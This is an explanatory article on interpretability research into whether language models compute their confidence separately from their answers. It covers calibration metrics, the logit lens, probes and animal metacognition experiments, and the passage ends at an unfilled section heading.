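# Is a language model's confidence computed separately from its answer?

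## What do "answer", "confidence" and "separate" mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, outputs one piece, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability it gave the answer, patterns in its internal activity, and the confidence it expresses when asked are all signals of how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers are trying to find out whether these signals come from the computation that picks the answer or from a separate one.

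If a language model's confidence is only its answer's own score repeated, then a model that gives a wrong answer a high score will also have high confidence in it, and asking "are you sure?" cannot expose the mistake. If there is some further evaluation, engineers might use it to detect guesses, or correct the confidence without changing the answers. But "answer", "confidence" and "separate" each have more than one meaning here, and two findings can seem to conflict only because researchers used one of the words differently.

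### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that consists of a stack of layers (28 in the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, 62 in Gemma 3 27B). Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own position in the sequence. At every position the network keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, the vector after layer *L* is a running sum:

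h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 represents the token itself, and Attn and MLP are what a layer's attention and multilayer perceptron contribute. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP transforms the information at one position at a time and often retrieves facts. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

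At each position in the text, a language model can use information only from that position and earlier ones. At the position just before the answer, it therefore cannot use the answer it goes on to write. At the post-answer position, which is the token immediately after the answer (often a line break), it can use the whole question and the whole answer.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the current position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, if we consider only the four answer tokens in a multiple-choice question, A to D, logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give A a probability of about 0.81, B about 0.11, and C and D about 0.04 each. Halving every logit keeps A first but lowers its probability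 to about 0.55. Doubling the original logits raises it to about 0.98, and adding 10 to each of them leaves all the probabilities the same.

The gaps between the logits set the probabilities, and their order determines the answer if the model always outputs the top-scoring token. In that case, a part of the network that only stretched or shrank the gaps would change the model's confidence but never its answer. Many systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then halving the logits makes B come up about 20% of the time instead of 11%.

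### Three things that go by the name of confidence

The 0.81 in the example is the *answer probability*, the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to the answer it chose. For a single-letter answer, this is just the probability of that letter. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. Researchers often average over the tokens to remove this effect of length. Even then, a low figure may reflect uncertainty about phrasing more than uncertainty about the fact, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer.

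An *internal correctness signal* is information in the model's activations (the numbers in the residual stream and the components that write to it) that predicts whether the answer is right. Researchers find such signals by comparing activations on questions the model got right with those on questions it got wrong. This comparison needs an answer key, which the model does not have, so finding a signal does not show that it affects the model's behaviour.

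*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "almost certain". The model generates it the same way it generates any other answer. It uses the logits to choose the token "90", just as it did to choose the letter A at an earlier position. The token "90" also has its own probability, which is a different quantity from the 90% confidence it expresses.

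The three kinds of confidence can disagree about the same answer. A model might choose A with a probability of 0.55, have activations that indicate A is very likely right, and state a confidence of 70%. Whether confidence is separate from the answer is therefore a different question for each kind. The answer probability comes from the same logits that determine the answer, so the question is whether anything in the network can change the gaps between the logits without changing their order. The other two might be computed separately, or they might be imprecise copies of the answer probability.

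### How to score a confidence signal

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at a confidence of 0.8, about eighty are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

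AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A confidence signal can rank answers well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right, with a confidence of 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.95 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, because every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. But all ten answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.5, so its ECE is 0.47. A second model also gets five right but gives a confidence of 0.5 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Real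 models show milder differences between the two measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of two models. Qwen 2.5 7B had better calibration than Gemma 3 27B (an ECE of 0.06, against 0.12) but worse ranking (an AUROC of 0.65, against 0.71).

Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 fixes the overconfident model's calibration completely, and leaves its AUROC unchanged because the values stay in the same order. No such relabelling can improve the ranking of the model that always gives 0.5, because its confidence values contain no information about which answers are right. This matters for any claim that confidence is separate, because adjusting calibration may require only a change of scale, while better ranking requires evidence about which answers are right.

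Psychologists who study metacognition, the evaluation of one's own thinking, make much the same distinction. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) distinguish between metacognitive sensitivity (how well a person's confidence tracks whether their choices are correct) and metacognitive bias (a tendency to give high or low confidence ratings overall).

### What the research tools can show

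The *logit lens* applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. A researcher can use it to track the scores of A, B, C and D through the network and find the layer from which A's score stays highest. The method is reliable only if earlier layers already use the same format as the final layer. If they don't, the lens may return noise even when the residual stream holds a definite answer in another format.

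A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. A linear probe, the common kind, multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. To look for an internal correctness signal, researchers run the model on thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, fit the probe's weights on part of the data and test them on the rest. A high AUROC on the held-out data shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it.

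A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, explains that this can happen because researchers train the probe after the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's training. The review describes experiments that removed a property, such as part of speech, from the activations by repeatedly fitting a linear probe and deleting the direction it found. In some cases, removing a property that probes had read very well hardly hurt the model's performance. Other experiments in the review found that probes did pick out features the model uses, so a good probe is a reason to test whether the model uses the property.

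The features a truth probe relies on can differ greatly from those that most affect the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B, instructing the model to give false verdicts on factual statements by answering "True" or "False". The team split the activations at one layer into about 16,000 simpler features. They ranked these by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each moved the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped the verdict on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features found only on the probe's list flipped it on about 6%, and removing random ones on 1%, though removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own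 reading by far the most. The contrast was weaker (12.2% against 8.5%) when the team ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, so the probe-only features do affect the verdict, but less than the probe's reliance on them would suggest.

Conversely, a failed probe does not prove that a region is unused. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports parts of the middle layers where probes recover little about the count, but replacing the activations changes the model's answer. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those activations no longer has an effect.

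Finding out what a model uses requires intervening on it. In *ablation*, researchers remove a component or an activation, or replace it with its average over many inputs, and record what gets worse. They use the average because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, in which case the damage would be weak evidence of what the part normally does. If the confidence gets worse but the answers don't, the confidence depended on that part in some way that the answers did not. A null result is harder to interpret, because transformers often process the same information in several places. Removing one component may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it, since other parts can make up for the loss.

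*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers can run the model on one question it is confident about and one it is not, copy the vector at a single layer and position from one run to the other, and check whether the confidence shifts to match the run the vector came from. If it does, the vector carries something sufficient to change the confidence. It is less clear what that something is, because the vector also contains information about the topic, the wording and the answer. Careful experiments therefore include control swaps between questions of equal confidence, to measure how much of the change comes from swapping alone.

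*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations. A common method subtracts the average activation on low-confidence answers from the average on high-confidence ones, scales the difference, and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs. If stated confidence rises, the direction has a causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more than this, because the added vector can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one set of questions may also fail on another.

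### Five senses of "separate"

Claims that confidence is separate from the answer usually mean one of the following.

| Sense | A result that would support it | What that result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Different layers | The leading option stops changing at one layer, and the confidence goes on changing in later layers | A single process that settles the order early and then widens the gaps looks the same |
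| Different token positions | Interventions at the post-answer position change the stated confidence, and the same interventions at the position that produces the answer do not | The later position may hold a copy of something that an earlier one computed |
| Different components | Ablating some attention heads or MLP neurons changes the confidence and spares the answers, and ablating others does the reverse | Both groups may work from the same input |
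| Different directions in activation space | At one layer and position, steering along one direction shifts the confidence, and steering along another shifts the answer | The two directions may be two summaries of the same evidence |
| Different information | The activations predict correctness better than anything one can compute from the answer's logits | The model may never use the surplus |

None of these senses of "separate" implies the others. A component in the last layer that halves every logit is a separate component in a separate layer, but it adds no information about whether A is right. Conversely, one vector at one position could hold both the choice and some independent evidence about its correctness, so the information would be separate even though it is stored in the same place. Separate information matters most for catching errors. Separate components and directions matter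 more to an engineer who wants to adjust confidence without changing answers.

For components and directions, the strongest test is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes the confidence but not the answer, and a different intervention changes the answer but not the confidence. The first result alone is much weaker evidence of separate computation, because it can occur even when both come from the same logits. For example, if damage adds random noise of up to 0.9 in either direction to each of the earlier logits 4, 2, 1 and 1, A's score never drops below 3.1 and B's never rises above 2.9, so the answer is always A. Yet the probability of A can land anywhere between about 0.41 and 0.96. Confidence depends on the exact gaps between the logits, while the answer depends only on their order, so mild damage to a shared system tends to affect confidence first. The second result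 is needed to rule this explanation out.

In the reverse case, an intervention "spares" the confidence only if it preserves the relation between confidence and correctness. Suppose an intervention exchanges the logits of A and B. The answer changes to B and the answer probability stays at 0.81. If an unchanged number were enough, halving the logits and exchanging two of them would together make a double dissociation inside a single list of four scores, and the test would be worthless. But if the intervention forces a wrong answer and the confidence drops accordingly, something in the network still carries information about which answer is correct. That would prove that the answer and the confidence are not one readout, although the two processes might still share something upstream.

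### First-order and second-order accounts

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about the same question in animals and people. On a *first-order account*, confidence comes from the same signal that selects the answer, so it rises as the evidence favours one option more strongly. On a *second-order account*, confidence comes from an additional, partly independent evaluation of the choice.

The classic evidence for the first-order side comes from *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009). Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and made an eye movement to show which of two directions they thought it was drifting in. A correct answer earned a drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished, and looking at it earned a smaller but certain drink, about 80% of the full one. The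 monkeys didn't know in advance whether this safe option would appear, so they had to decide on a direction every time. They took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they passed it up, they were right more often than on equally difficult trials that had not offered it. This suggests that they were responding to how certain they were on that trial, and not just to how hard the motion was to judge.

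Meanwhile, the experimenters recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, where cells fire more as evidence accumulates for one of the eye movements. Firing was high when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred target and low when it chose the opposite one. Intermediate firing predicted that the monkey would choose the safe option, even before that option appeared. One variable seemed to provide both the choice and the certainty, and Kiani and Shadlen concluded that certainty in this task can be explained without metacognition. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial network that, after training on a similar task with a safe option, also represented its decisions and its confidence with a common variable.

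Recording activity is closer to probing than to ablation, though, and the same neurons can represent different quantities. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded many neurons at once in this brain area. Just before the eye movement, the average activity of the neurons that favour the chosen target reaches a standard level whether the decision was easy or hard, so the average carries almost no information about confidence. A decoder that weighted the neurons individually could still predict whether the choice was correct, with an AUROC of 0.72. Some neurons were more active when the evidence had been strong and others when the decision had taken long, and these differences cancel in the average. In the terms used above, choice and confidence shared a place but had different directions. The monkeys did not report their confidence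 in these sessions, so, as is usual with probing, it remains unknown whether their brains use the signal.

Interventions in animals have produced different patterns of results. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports silencing small clusters of cells in a motion-sensitive visual area while monkeys did the dots task with the safe option. The monkeys' choices and confidence both shifted temporarily, as we would expect if the silencing altered evidence that both use.

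An experiment on rats found the pattern that favours separateness. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained rats to judge which of two odours dominated a mixture and go to the matching port. If the choice was right, water arrived after an unpredictable delay, but nothing signalled a mistake. The rat had to keep waiting or give up and start a new trial, so the time it was willing to wait served as a measure of its confidence. Rats waited longer after choices that were more likely to be correct. The experimenters then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in predicting rewards, in four of the rats. Their accuracy and average waiting time stayed the same, but they waited less after correct choices and longer after errors than before, so their waiting time tracked correctness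 less closely.

This is a clean single dissociation, and because the average waiting time did not change, it is unlikely that the drug simply made the animals impatient. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that lowered accuracy but left confidence intact. Accuracy did fall in two other rats whose injections also reached the piriform cortex, which the odour task seems to need, but those injections can't provide that evidence because they were in the orbitofrontal cortex as well. Lak and colleagues think it likely that choice and confidence arise together in perceptual areas and that the orbitofrontal cortex then receives the result. If so, the experiment shows that using confidence has its own machinery, but it doesn't show how confidence arises.

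### Why a first-order system cannot catch its own mistake

Fleming and Daw described both accounts with one family of mathematical models. The world is in one of two states, say leftward motion (d = −1) or rightward motion (d = 1). The subject receives an internal sample, X_act, which equals d plus random noise, and chooses "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct, based on a second sample, X_conf.

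In the first-order model the two samples are identical. With noise of variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability of rightward motion as 1/(1 + e^(−2X)). A sample of 0.3 makes that probability 0.65, so the subject chooses "right" with a confidence of 0.65. A sample of −0.3 makes it 0.35, so the subject chooses "left", again with a confidence of 0.65. Confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because the subject always chooses the direction that the sample makes more likely. The dots may have been moving the other way, but the model cannot represent that error because its only evidence is the sample that produced it.

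In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, evidence keeps accumulating after the choice. If the subject chooses "right" on a sample of 0.3 and then receives a second, independent sample of −1, the total is −0.7, the probability of rightward motion drops to 0.20, and the subject now rates its own choice as probably wrong. Recordings from people suggest that something like this happens. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* found that evidence keeps accumulating after people choose, even without further sensory input, and that it contributes to their later judgements of whether they were right.

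The full second-order model treats X_act and X_conf as two correlated samples, each with its own amount of noise. The part that computes confidence has no direct access to X_act. It infers whether the decision was correct from X_conf and the action taken, much as one would judge another person's performance. The action itself therefore counts as evidence. In one simulation, X_conf was exactly zero, favouring neither direction, but confidence was still about 0.7 because the simulated chooser was usually reliable. If the model is right, people should distinguish their correct choices from their incorrect ones better when they rate their confidence after choosing than when they rate it before, and an experiment with anagrams found this. When the correlation is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the model reduces to the first-order one.

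A language model's being more confident when it is right does not by itself favour either account. In many experiments, confidence in correct choices rises as the choices get easier, and confidence in errors falls as the evidence against them gets stronger. All three models in the theory produce this pattern, so the pattern alone does not show self-monitoring.

With more than two options, a first-order system can judge that its choice is probably wrong, but it cannot rate any single alternative above that choice. For example, a model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 chooses A, and it can calculate from the same numbers that A is more likely wrong than right, but no other option has a higher probability. A language model that samples its tokens at random is an exception, because it may output C even though A has a higher logit. Apparent error detection may then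 be only a comparison of the logits. An experimenter can rule this out by having the model always output its top-scoring token.

In an appendix, Kumaran and colleagues apply the two accounts to language models. On the first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the answer probability, and on the second-order account, it draws on partly independent signals. A transformer could work either way, since by the post-answer position it has done many further computations that take the finished answer as part of their input. But to catch a mistake, the confidence has to contain some evidence about the right answer that the choice did not use, so a second computation is not enough by itself. Suppose the confidence side receives only a noisy copy of X_act. The two variables then differ, they may sit in different layers, and an experimenter could disturb one of them alone. But every value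 of X_act that could have led to the choice favours that choice, so the chance that the choice was right, averaged over all those values, still cannot fall below a half. If such a system flagged an error whenever its noisy copy favoured the other answer, more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

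## Is the answer fixed in earlier layers than the confidence?

If a language model separately evaluated its answer before producing the answer token, it would need to have an answer first. The leading option would therefore stop changing at some layer, while the confidence kept changing in later layers. Several teams have looked for this gap by applying the logit lens to every layer. They often find it on multiple-choice questions, but the confidence could change in later layers without the model evaluating whether the answer is right.

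### When the leading token settles

The *saturation layer* is the layer after which the top token in the logit lens no longer changes. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the remaining layers do. They defined saturation layers for the second-ranked token, the third-ranked token and so on, and measured them in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on 60,000 tokens of news text. On average, the top token settled first, then the second, then the third, and so on down the ranking. In one example, the top token, "toy", settled at layer 44, the second, "ball", at layer 45, and the third, "ribbon", at layer 46. They found the same order in an image classifier and, for the first three ranks, in a speech recogniser.

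This matters for confidence because the answer's probability also depends on the other options' logits. If options A to D have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a later layer raises B's to 3.5, A still leads, but its probability drops from 0.81 to 0.59. The answer's probability therefore cannot be final until the other logits are. How early the runner-up settles also seems to be related to whether it is correct. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the runner-up was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer.

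Still, the order is weaker evidence of a staged process than it looks, because the definition nearly guarantees part of it. For first place to change after second place has settled, a token from third place or lower has to move into first while the old leader drops below second, all in one layer. Ordinarily, the top two tokens swap, so both places change at once. A GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing about which answers are right, also showed the order, up to fourth place. Lioubashevski and colleagues attribute the order to the architecture.

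They also propose that the network switches from one task (finding the top token) to the next (finding the second). To test this, they took pairs of positions in the same text that led to the same top token, one early and one late, and copied the early one's vector into the other run. Vectors from the saturation layer or later usually made the token settle immediately, while vectors from before it almost never did. This result fits a switch, but it also fits a lead that builds up gradually. A vector in which the token already leads by a safe margin would have the same effect, and a vector from just before saturation has, by definition, a different token on top.

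The analysis also leaves out every position whose top token settled in the last 15% of layers, because too few layers remain to study. For open factual questions, that may be where answers usually settle. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to short factual answers that models such as Mistral-7B gave with a probability of at least 0.95. The final top token took a permanent lead only past 85% of the depth, at layers 27 to 31 of 32. Its lead over the runner-up was close to zero until then, and grew to more than four logit points within three layers. The answer and the confidence in it appeared together, and the curves for right and wrong answers were almost the same. Because the study selected answers with a final probability of at least 0.95, it was unlikely to detect confidence falling at the end. But it shows that a long interval between answer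 and confidence is not a general feature of these models.

### Accuracy levels off before calibration does

The best-known evidence for such an interval comes from Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option, exam-style questions in 57 subjects, split into four subject groups of about 3,000 to 4,700 questions each. They applied the logit lens after every layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer letter. From the resulting answers and confidences, they computed each layer's accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

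In Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, accuracy stays near the chance level of 25% for the early layers, starts to rise at layer 22 and levels off by about layer 26. ECE behaves differently. It climbs after layer 25, peaks around layer 28 and then falls until the last layer, while accuracy barely moves. The three other models in the study have the same late peak:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
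|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |

Joshi and colleagues call the last stretch of layers a "confidence correction phase". In their account, the model first forms a decision, then becomes overconfident in it, and finally corrects its confidence. Earlier work attributed the regulation of confidence to "entropy neurons" in the final layers, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it is spread over more of the network.

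In the table, accuracy levels off between layers 17 and 27, depending on the model, but ECE always peaks at layer 27 or 28. In Llama-3-8B, ECE rises about eight layers after accuracy levels off. The timing of the peak seems to depend on the distance to the output. If the late layers were reacting to a finished decision, one might expect ECE to peak earlier in models whose accuracy levels off earlier.

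The team then looked for something in the residual stream that could be responsible. They took the last three layers of Phi-2, where calibration improves, and averaged what those layers add:

c_i = (A_i − A_{i−1}) / ‖A_i − A_{i−1}‖

ĉ = (c_29 + c_30 + c_31) / 3

Here A_i is the residual stream after layer *i*, and the double bars denote a vector's length, so each c_i is one layer's update scaled to length one. The average, ĉ, is their "calibration direction". (An appendix instead describes it as the product of linear probes aligned with calibration error.) They steered the model by replacing A_i with A_i + ηĉ, where η is a small positive number. At layers from 22 onwards, this lowered both ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. They computed the direction from the humanities questions alone, but it also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out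 plausible falsehoods.

### What the late fall in ECE could be

Answers can keep changing between layers even when accuracy stays the same. If 5% of answers go from wrong to right between layers 26 and 31 and another 5% go from right to wrong, accuracy is unchanged, but 10% of the answers are different. Each question's saturation layer would show where its answer stopped changing, but Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy over whole groups of questions.

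Even if the answers don't change, a fall in ECE doesn't show that the model works out which answers deserve less confidence, as the word "correction" suggests. For example, if a model gets 60% of questions right and its average confidence at layer 28 is 0.85, its ECE is at least 0.25. If the next three layers shrink the gaps between the logits by the same factor on every question until average confidence is 0.62, the ECE can drop to as little as 0.02 without any answer changing and without the network using any evidence about which answers are wrong. The AUROC at each layer would help to distinguish uniform shrinking from selective correction, because uniform shrinking should hardly change it, but the study reports only accuracy, ECE and MCE.

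The overconfidence at layer 28 may also just be an artifact of applying the final readout before later layers have finished adding to the residual stream. When developers train a language model to predict text, they score the probabilities from the last layer. Nothing in that training requires the residual stream at layer 28 to give calibrated probabilities when multiplied by the final readout.

Belrose and colleagues designed the *tuned lens* in 2023 to address this common worry about the logit lens. Lioubashevski and colleagues describe it as learning a separate linear transformation and shift for each layer, fitted so that the resulting logits match the final layer's as closely as possible. If a layer holds the answer in a different format, the tuned lens translates it before the readout.

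The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. It is fitted to match the final output, so it can hide real differences between a layer and the output. Lioubashevski and colleagues therefore preferred the plain lens for studying lower-ranked tokens. Joshi and colleagues also used only the plain lens, but comparing the two lenses would help explain the correction phase. If the peak at layer 28 vanished under the tuned lens, the residual stream would already contain the information needed for calibrated confidence, and the last three layers would mostly be translating it. If the peak remained, those layers would probably be adding information.

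Even with the model's own readout, measuring something different can remove the peak. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B on a version of MMLU translated into 15 languages. Joshi and colleagues scored each layer on its own prediction, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the probability each layer gave to the final layer's answer. If a layer gives B a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.2, and the final answer is A, the first method records a confidence of 0.7 in B and the second records 0.2 in A. With the second method, the ECE for English fell steadily through to the last layer, with no late period of overconfidence. The measure may not be the only reason for the different results, because the studies also used different model versions and prompts (Zhou and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question). But the three-phase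 pattern evidently does not appear with every method.

For most other languages, Zhou and colleagues found that calibration was best in the late middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. At the final layer, the ECE averaged 0.23 outside English, against 0.05 in English. Taking the confidence from a single earlier layer, chosen on separate data, cut the average ECE across languages from 0.22 to 0.14 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. So in this model the last layers made both calibration and the ranking of answers somewhat worse. In Aya, a model built for many languages, using an earlier layer improved the ECE but slightly lowered the AUROC. The final layers therefore don't improve calibration on every input, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these layers specialise in English output.

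The last layers also don't always restrain confidence. Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that training, wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common, and the last layers produced the wide gaps in those answers.

The steering experiment doesn't resolve these doubts, even though it is an intervention. ĉ consists of the model's own final updates, so adding it at layer 27 pushes the residual stream in the direction it was about to go anyway, towards a better calibrated output. The readout at layer 27 should therefore improve even if the last layers only change the format. The relevant test is whether steering makes the final output better calibrated than the unmodified model's.

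Joshi and colleagues also do not report what happens when they add random vectors of the same length. This control matters because a normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the readout. Adding a sizeable vector unrelated to the options reduces the share of the stream that favours one option over another, so the gaps between the logits are narrower after rescaling. In an overconfident state, that alone would reduce ECE and leave accuracy intact.

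They also report that when they tried to find and use such a direction in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the results were inconsistent and calibration did not reliably improve, even though ECE falls in the late layers of all three models. This counts against a common mechanism. It also counts slightly against the deflationary reading, because if adding final updates merely moved a state towards the output, we would expect it to work in any model with the same curve. Perhaps the final updates in those models vary so much from question to question that their average is not a useful direction.

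The other limit concerns the type of task. On questions about everyday cause and effect, grammar, the sentiment of film reviews and common falsehoods, Phi-2's accuracy rises gradually up to about layer 28. Accuracy and confidence then change over the same layers, and there is no plateau against which to see a correction. Llama-3-8B did show the late phase on the cause-and-effect questions, but it performed poorly on the rest. The clearest evidence thus comes from questions that test knowledge and have one-letter answers. (Whether a model settles on an answer before it writes out its reasoning is a different matter, and concerns positions in the text instead of layers.)

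### A second test, with fake news

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) later applied the method to a new task in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles from three collections were real or fake, with the two options labelled A and B in random order. In all nine combinations of model and collection, accuracy rose in the upper layers and levelled off, while ECE rose and then fell. In the best case, Llama on a collection called LUN, the final accuracy was 0.87 and the final ECE was only 0.016.

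The replication shows that the curve is not specific to MMLU, but it uses the same lens, so the doubts about the lens remain. Singh and colleagues note that in the middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter, so they rely only on the upper layers. They also try a second measure of confidence, restricted to A and B. At the final layer it agrees with the first to within about 0.05 on all the large effects, but they do not compare the two measures layer by layer.

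Their main experiment gives more evidence about what the late layers do. They used a language model's rewrites of the articles, in which fake stories were written in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of a tabloid. Accuracy dropped to between 56% and 69% of its original value. Under the strongest of these attacks, it was below 0.5 for every model and collection, which is worse than guessing. Confidence hardly changed. For Llama on LUN, accuracy averaged over the attacks was about 0.49 and the ECE was about 0.33. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from about 0.87 to about 0.82, while its accuracy fell by 0.38.

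Rewriting the articles in a neutral or objective tone changed the ECE by at most 0.10, whereas a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. The sensational versions may be unusual enough to disrupt the models on any task, and Singh and colleagues say they cannot rule this out without a control task on the same articles.

An independent check on the answer should have lowered confidence when the answers were wrong. We would expect this result if the late layers shrink the gaps by about the same amount for every question. That amount happens to suit the models' accuracy on ordinary articles but is far too small on rewritten ones. But the result also fits a real evaluation that depends on the same stylistic cues as the answer. Such an evaluation would fail when those cues led to a wrong answer, much as a second-order system gains little when its two samples share most of their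 noise.

### Why trained probes do best in the middle

Trained probes give a different result for where confidence is. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested two vision-language models, which answer questions about images and videos. The questions were about text in the picture, such as a speed limit of 50 that a model might misread as 60. For each layer, the team averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and trained a small neural network to predict whether the answer was right. They scored these probes by abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the probe accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

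On three of the four datasets, the score rose with depth and then fell. It peaked around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 20 to 30 in Gemma3-12B. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that its probes work best between layers 16 and 24 and often get worse towards the final layers.

This seems to contradict the English-language results, in which calibration is best at the last layer. Joshi and colleagues noticed a similar conflict with research on image classifiers, where trained probes gave the best calibration in the middle layers, and they suggest the architecture and the measurement method as possible reasons. The method alone can make a large difference. The logit lens applies fixed weights used to predict the next token, while a probe learns weights for its own task. For example, one number in the residual stream might give A's lead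 over B, and another might record how familiar the topic is. If the second number has no effect on the logits, the lens can't detect it, but a probe can combine the two.

The scores also measure different things. Doubling all the logits at some layer could make the ECE of the lens there much worse. A probe trained on that layer would do equally well by learning smaller weights, since abstention accuracy depends only on separating right answers from wrong ones. A middle layer can therefore contain the most readable evidence about correctness while the last layers have the most effect on the size of the probability.

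The middle-layer peak does not mean that the model computes its confidence before its answer. Yao and colleagues read activations at the answer's own tokens, so part of any answer longer than one token was already in the text. Joshi and colleagues read them at the position before the answer.

The evidence may not fade in the late layers at all. On the fourth dataset, OCRBench v2, the probes stayed accurate through most of the network after an initial rise. Yao and colleagues consider this set of 10,000 questions by far the most comprehensive benchmark for reading text in images, and they conclude that a probe with enough varied training data can find the signal in late layers too. If so, the decline on the other datasets partly reflects how hard the signal is to learn from limited data. They attribute the decline to assistant training, which they expect to disturb the final layers most, but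 they did not compare models before and after that training.

The probes found information that the answer probability doesn't provide. On OCRBench v2, a vote among the probes from Qwen's five best layers reached an abstention accuracy of 0.79, against 0.67 for the answer probability. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of marked answers, while the answer probability was only given a cut-off point. Some of what the probes learned was also specific to the dataset. Probes trained on charts, maps and web pages scored 0.76 on new questions of that type but 0.50 on OCRBench v2.

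An experiment could connect the two lines of research by removing the correctness signal that a probe finds in the middle layers and checking whether ECE still falls at the end. If the late layers use that signal to select which answers get less confidence, removing it should make the final probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the late layers shrink every gap alike, removing it should make little difference. None of these studies has tried this, so the layer curves show the order of events in some models and tasks, but not whether the later event is an evaluation of the earlier one.

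## Can parts of the network change the confidence and leave the answer alone?

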